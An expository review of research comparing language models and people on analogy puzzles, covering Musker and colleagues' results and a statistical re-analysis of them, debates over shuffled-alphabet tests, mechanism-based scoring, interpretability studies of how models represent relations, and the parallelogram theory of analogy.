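The reference answer is "*", because humans are mammals. But the cat, the horse and the dog are also the only animals listed with four legs, so a solver who takes the asterisk to mean "has four legs" accounts for all seven rows and answers "!". The longer puzzle about legs and mammals has the same ambiguity, and there the four-legs rule gives "! !". The rule is less plausible in that puzzle, because the number of symbols already gives the number of legs and a symbol meaning "has four legs" would be redundant.

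The first preprint called the scores "accuracy". Musker and colleagues later changed this to "match to reference", which is a better term because the scores measure only whether an answer agreed with theirs. A person who answers "!" for "human" may have drawn a good analogy but still scores zero. A model and a group of people with equal scores may also have missed the reference for quite different reasons, which the score doesn't show.

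### How firm the comparisons are

Musker and colleagues compared people and models with logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance of a match divided by the chance of a miss. In Defaults, the difference between GPT-4 and people had a coefficient of −0.77, with a *p*-value of 0.097. These figures correspond to 64 matches out of 72 answers for people and 63 out of 80 for GPT-4:

```
people: 64 / 8  = 8.0
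GPT-4:  63 / 17 = 3.7
ratio:  3.7 / 8.0 = 0.46 = exp(-0.77)
```

GPT-4's odds of a match were less than half of people's. The difference is not significant at the 0.05 level, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.19 to 1.15, so the data are consistent with GPT-4 being far worse than people or slightly better. A study of this size would detect a true gap as large as the one in the sample only about 40% of the time. Claude 3's result in the Categorial condition is similarly inconclusive, with a score of 0.55 against people's 0.73 and a *p*-value of 0.06. Neither difference is statistically significant, but this isn't enough to show that either model matches human performance.

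The regressions also treat every answer as independent, although each student gave four answers and each model answered the same questions repeatedly. Someone who has understood the task will tend to get all four right. If answers from one source correlate at 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of about

```
1 + (4 - 1) × 0.3 = 1.9
```

and the test statistics shrink by its square root, about 1.4. GPT-4's advantage over people in the Multi-Attribute condition would then no longer be significant, as its *z*-value would drop from 2.43 to about 1.8, below the threshold of 1.96. The effect of reordering the rows would survive, with *z*-values of about 3 instead of 4.

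The result for unrelated words looks more fragile, because it rests on only 14 people, eight in Randoms and six in the version with shuffled rows. The printed coefficients in fact fit 48 human answers, which would be 12 people. Everyone who took the first Randoms quiz got a perfect score, and Musker and colleagues found nothing about that quiz to explain it. Still, the gap is very large. Suppose, pessimistically, that each of 12 people counts as a single observation and so does each of GPT-4's 16 questions. The standard error of the gap is then

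```
sqrt(0.75 × 0.25 / 12 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 16) = 0.17
```

and the gap of 0.50 is about three times that. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be an accident of who turned up.

There is also an error in the test Musker and colleagues used to decide whether the gap between people and a model varies from one condition to another. The test compares a regression that allows the gap to vary, with log-likelihood *L*₁, and one that keeps it constant, with log-likelihood *L*₀. The standard statistic is twice the difference between them. An appendix to the study multiplies the difference by the degrees of freedom instead:

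```
standard: 2  × (L1 - L0)
appendix: df × (L1 - L0)
```

With 7 degrees of freedom in Study 1 and 4 in Study 2, this inflates the statistic by factors of 3.5 and 2. The corrected values are:

| | Printed | Corrected | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, GPT-4 | 115.2 | 32.9 | below 0.001 |
| Study 1, Claude 3 | 173.7 | 49.6 | below 0.001 |
| Study 2, GPT-4 | 39.7 | 19.8 | below 0.001 |
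| Study 2, Claude 3 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 0.21 |

The analysis itself must have used this formula, not just the write-up, because running the standard test on the Study 2 scores gives 5.8 and 19.8, exactly half the printed values. Four conditions should also give 3 degrees of freedom, not 4, which lowers the last *p*-value to about 0.12, still well short of significance.

Three of the four conclusions still hold after the correction. The conclusion that the gap between Claude 3 and people varied across the conditions of Study 2 no longer holds, so Claude 3 looks more like people in that study than the published test implied. The correction also removes an oddity, since the published test showed that the gap varied even though Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any single condition.

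## Whether matching scores make a language model an explanation of human analogy

Claude 3 did about as well as the Brown students on the clothing puzzle and on the puzzles about animals and relatives, but that does not yet make it an explanation of how the students solved them. Musker and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-possibly explanations, which give one way something could come about, and how-actually explanations, which give the way it did. If a painting vanishes from a locked house, "a thief could have climbed through the skylight" explains how the theft was possible, but showing that it happened that way requires evidence such as footprints on the roof.

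In the 2025 article, Musker and colleagues conclude that language models might offer a how-possibly explanation of human analogy but are unlikely to offer a how-actually one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The puzzles require people to re-represent everyday concepts, that is, to work out which of their properties matter.
2. Existing theories of analogy do not explain how people do this.
3. Some language models match people on the puzzles.
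4. Those models therefore show one way in which the ability could arise.
5. Reordering the rows or using unrelated words hurts the models much more than it hurts people.
6. The models therefore probably do not solve the puzzles as people do.

### How far the argument reaches

Not every puzzle requires re-representation; a solver can complete the basic shape puzzle from the strings alone. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, go further and classify the whole task as "symbolic analogies", which generally carry no meaning and so reveal little about language understanding. That description fits the shape puzzle but not the one about legs and egg-laying, because a solver must know something about humans to work out the string for "human".

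The claim about existing theories also needs some care, because Petersen and colleagues list several kinds of re-representation that researchers had defined by 2003. A person can turn "the planet is smaller than the sun" into "the sun is larger than the planet", drop a detail such as the elliptical shape of an orbit, treat eight planets as one group, or split an object that plays two roles. Theorists have names for these operations but lack a working program that selects the right one for an everyday concept without someone first specifying which properties matter.

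The move from matching scores to a how-possibly explanation is the hardest to accept. A network's success on the puzzles proves that a solution exists, but this explains little until someone can say how the network solves them. Researchers do know roughly how the network learned, and Musker and colleagues used this in the 2024 preprint to argue against a long-standing view that neural networks need built-in symbolic machinery to handle analogy robustly. If Claude 3 has no such machinery, its success counts against that view, however it works inside. This is a how-possibly explanation of where the ability comes from, and a loose one for people, who learn from far less text. It does not explain the steps between seeing "chicken" and writing two exclamation marks.

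In the preprint, Musker and colleagues described the models as "approaching human-level performance" but "not yet entirely human like", and suggested that the gap might close as models grew. The 2025 wording concerns a different gap, between how a model solves analogies and how people do. A larger model could reach a perfect score without closing that gap, and it would still offer no how-actually explanation of human analogy.

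Gentner has proposed that comparing things teaches children to notice relations, which helps them learn language, and that language in turn makes relations easier to reason about. In the preprint, Musker and colleagues also made the more ambitious suggestion that language models might go through a similar cycle, though they added that verifying this would take much more work. Their experiments could not test it because they used only fully trained models. Testing it would require following a model through training to see whether its gains in language and in analogy depend on each other. The how-possibly claim, which the 2025 article puts first, does not depend on how a model develops during training.

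### Failures with other causes

The argument that models work differently from people rests on the puzzles they get wrong, and some of those errors may have little to do with analogy. GPT-4 did badly when the length of a string stood for a number, so Musker and colleagues gave it plain arithmetic with asterisks:

```
* * * + * = * * * *
* * * * * - * * = * * *
* * * * * * - * * * = ?
```

The correct answer is three asterisks, and GPT-4 gave too many. A model that cannot produce the right number of asterisks will fail the puzzle about legs even if it understands the analogy. But GPT-4 might still have failed the puzzle even if it could count.

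Wording mattered even more. In the Only RHS condition, which shows only the strings, small changes to the prompt moved GPT-4's score from about 20% to about 100%. Most of the low scores came from prompts without an arrow at the end, which GPT-4 often followed with a new question instead of finishing the last one. A researcher who saw only the 20% score might have concluded that GPT-4 could not continue a simple pattern.

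In the Random Finals condition, where only the last word is unrelated, GPT-4's score ranged from near zero to almost 40%. It improved when the instructions asked the model to complete a pattern rather than draw the word on the left. This weakens the conclusion that GPT-4 cannot ignore unrelated words, since the usual instructions told it to draw them. The students did better with the same instructions, so there is a real difference between them and the model, but part of it may be how literally each takes an instruction.

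When Musker and colleagues gave Claude 3 a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model reason before answering, its scores fell to low levels in every condition. They printed its five attempts at the earlier puzzle with percent signs, in which a square is "E K C", a rectangle is "E % K % C" and a circle is "C K E". The oval should be "C % K % E". Claude 3 answered "O K O" three times, "O K L" once and "O K E" once. Each attempt tried to derive the letters from the spelling of the words or from the shape itself, treated K as the fixed middle letter, and omitted the percent signs. Claude 3 had re-represented the words, but by the wrong property. The researchers had also instructed it to finish well within 100 words, because in earlier runs it had run out of space or answered old questions first. This limit may have lowered its scores, although the printed attempts go wrong in their first lines.

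DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 trained to reason at length, solved the same puzzle in two ways. It first treated the oval as a stretched circle and put percent signs between the circle's letters. It then identified the circle's string as the square's string backwards, reversed the rectangle's string, and got the same answer. Musker and colleagues tried R1 on this one puzzle only, so the result is weak evidence about its general ability. But it suggests that Claude 3's trouble with written reasoning was a limitation of that model and not of language models in general.

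### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

These results are part of a debate that began in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy without training on them. They tested it on digit matrices modeled on a standard intelligence test, letter-string problems, four-word analogies and stories. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) says that GPT-3 beat the average person on all the matrix problems, the letter strings and three of four sets of word analogies. People did better on the stories.

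Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied that GPT-3 might have seen similar letter strings in training. They changed the problems slightly, for instance by using an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, and GPT-3 failed on simple variations that people still solved.

Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger test with shuffled alphabets and with rows of symbols in place of letters. Donvito and Lieto report that 136 people got 75.3% right, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. In 39% of their errors, people had applied a sensible rule that the experimenters had not intended, such as always ending the string with the same letter. The figure was 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3.

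Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar order. When they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, it did about as well as people. The code did the counting, but GPT-4 still had to do the analogical part, which was working out which rule to program.

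The results of Musker and colleagues help both sides:

| Result | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 fails at asterisk arithmetic | Webb and colleagues | Poor counting can lower a score on analogies |
| Claude 3 matches people on newly written puzzles | Webb and colleagues | Memorized puzzles cannot explain it |
| GPT-3 gets only half of the basic puzzles | The critics | The original claim was about GPT-3 |
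| Reordering the rows hurts models but not people | The critics | The order of the rows has nothing to do with counting |
| Unrelated words hurt models much more than people | The critics | The same models can complete the strings when there are no words |

The GPT-3 result is weaker than it looks, because Musker and colleagues used text-davinci-002, while Webb and colleagues had used a later version, text-davinci-003. The effect of row order is the best evidence for the critics. Neither counting nor the wording of the instructions, which stayed the same, can explain it.

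### Scoring models against a theory

Both sides in that dispute judge models by their answers. Donvito and Lieto think answers matter less than mechanism. In their view, an airplane cannot explain how birds fly because it flies by such different means. They think language models likewise reproduce an output without the process that produces it in humans.

To make this measurable, they score each system on six requirements. Four come from structure-mapping theory: one-to-one pairing, matching roles, a preference for connected systems of relations, and carrying new inferences over to the target. Two come from a theory of metaphor on which "my lawyer is a shark" places the lawyer in a category of vicious beings. A system gets 1 or 0 for each requirement, and Donvito and Lieto weight the preference for connected systems and the use of categories at 0.3 each and the rest at 0.1:

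```
Structure-Mapping Engine: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.6
Language models:          0   + 0   + 0   + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.1
```

After a small adjustment, the published scores are 0.606 and 0.109.

The low score depends on some debatable decisions. Donvito and Lieto give language models a zero for preferring connected systems of relations, even though they call this an open question. A 1 would raise the total from 0.1 to 0.4. They are more generous about inference, where they give the point because the models' behavior is equivalent, even though they write that the models do not carry out inferences in the way the theory defines. By the strict standard they apply elsewhere, the total would be zero.

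They cite Musker and colleagues as evidence that language models do not pair objects one to one, since the models' answers change when the prompt changes or contains distractions. But the extra row in the Distracted condition lowered people's scores by about as much as the models'. By that reasoning, people would fail the one-to-one requirement too.

Musker and colleagues could also reply that the scoring assumes what is in dispute. The Structure-Mapping Engine earns all four points for structure-mapping because its designers built it from that theory. If the theory leaves out how people re-represent everyday concepts, as Musker and colleagues maintain, a high score measures agreement with an incomplete account. A how-possibly explanation also doesn't have to follow the human mechanism, so the low score counts mainly against a claim that Musker and colleagues don't make. Donvito and Lieto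 are still right that a model's answers alone don't show which mechanism produced them. Researchers can look inside a network to check whether it pairs objects or represents relations.

### What researchers have found inside models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested three open models (Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is "George Orwell". They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts. They also dropped any that the model could complete without the first pair, since "1984" alone might be enough to produce "Orwell". For each model, they compared 500 successes with 500 failures.

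A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Lee and colleagues used the model itself to translate activations into words. The activations for "Jane Austen" and "1984" held information about the writer and the book whether or not the model solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" appeared much more often when the model succeeded. So in many failures, the model had encoded the facts about each item but not the relation between them.

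Lee and colleagues used two repairs to separate finding a relation from applying it. They first replaced the opening pair in a failed analogy with one from a successful analogy about the same relation. In the cases that still failed, they copied activations from the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as".

| Failures corrected | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
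|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By copying, of those left | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Overall | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The copying figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best-performing combination of layers. Still, copying only moves information that the model has already computed, so in some failures the information was present but did not reach the place where the model needed it. People usually show the opposite pattern, according to earlier psychological work that Lee and colleagues cite. They find it hard to identify the relation and fairly easy to apply it. This difference is more direct evidence than a gap in scores that the models and people use different processes, though it comes from smaller models than GPT-4 or Claude 3.

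In a second experiment, the models had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a given story, when the wrong choice shared more words with it. Lee and colleagues counted pairs of words, one from the given story and one from a candidate, whose activations were each other's closest match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". The analogous story had more such pairs than the wrong one when a model chose correctly, but the wrong story had more in most layers when the model chose it.

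That looks like the pairing of objects that Donvito and Lieto say language models lack. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the measure counts only one-to-one matches and would find some in almost any two texts. Lee and colleagues also did not alter the pairs to see whether the model's choice would change, so the pairing may occur alongside a correct answer without causing it.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, illustrate how easily such evidence can mislead. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to rank passages by how closely they paralleled a given one, using only the activations of Llama 3 models. For parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, the probes scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers asked the models themselves to rank the passages, the models scored 0.17 to 0.18. But a ranking based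 only on how close together two phrases stood in the sermon scored 0.98, so the probes may have picked up little more than position. The prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove that clue. The gap between the scores therefore may not mean that the models had information about the parallels that they could not use.

There was no such gap for stories with the same moral, where probes and prompts both scored about 0.35 with Llama 3. When McGovern and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models scored about 0.82. These newer models are much better at this kind of analogy, but researchers outside the companies cannot inspect their activations, or those of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Llama 405B would be an obvious model to study because its weights are public and it did nearly as well as people on the basic shape puzzles, although it did poorly on the clothing puzzle.

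### Using models to test a theory about people

A model can also help to test a theory of human thinking without working as people do. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, took up an old proposal that words are points in a mental space. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a person would carry the step from A to B over to C:

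```
D = C + (B - A)
```

In a 2020 study, people often answered with a word that was merely similar to C, and their answers fit this formula poorly. Liu and colleagues wondered whether the formula was wrong or people were just bad at thinking of good answers. They gave the same 846 problems to six models, including GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and had people rate a large sample of the human and model answers on a seven-point scale.

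Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, though by at most 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", the models offered "shock", which raters preferred to the best human answer, "chaos". The models' answers also fit the parallelogram better. Liu and colleagues measured that fit in a separate set of word vectors, so the better fit does not show that the models use the parallelogram to compute their answers.

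The models' advantage came mostly from the many weak answers that people gave, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. Even among these, answers closer to the parallelogram got better ratings, whether a person or a model had produced them. The formula may therefore describe how people judge analogies better than how they come up with them. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the models produced their answers, because the ratings came from people.
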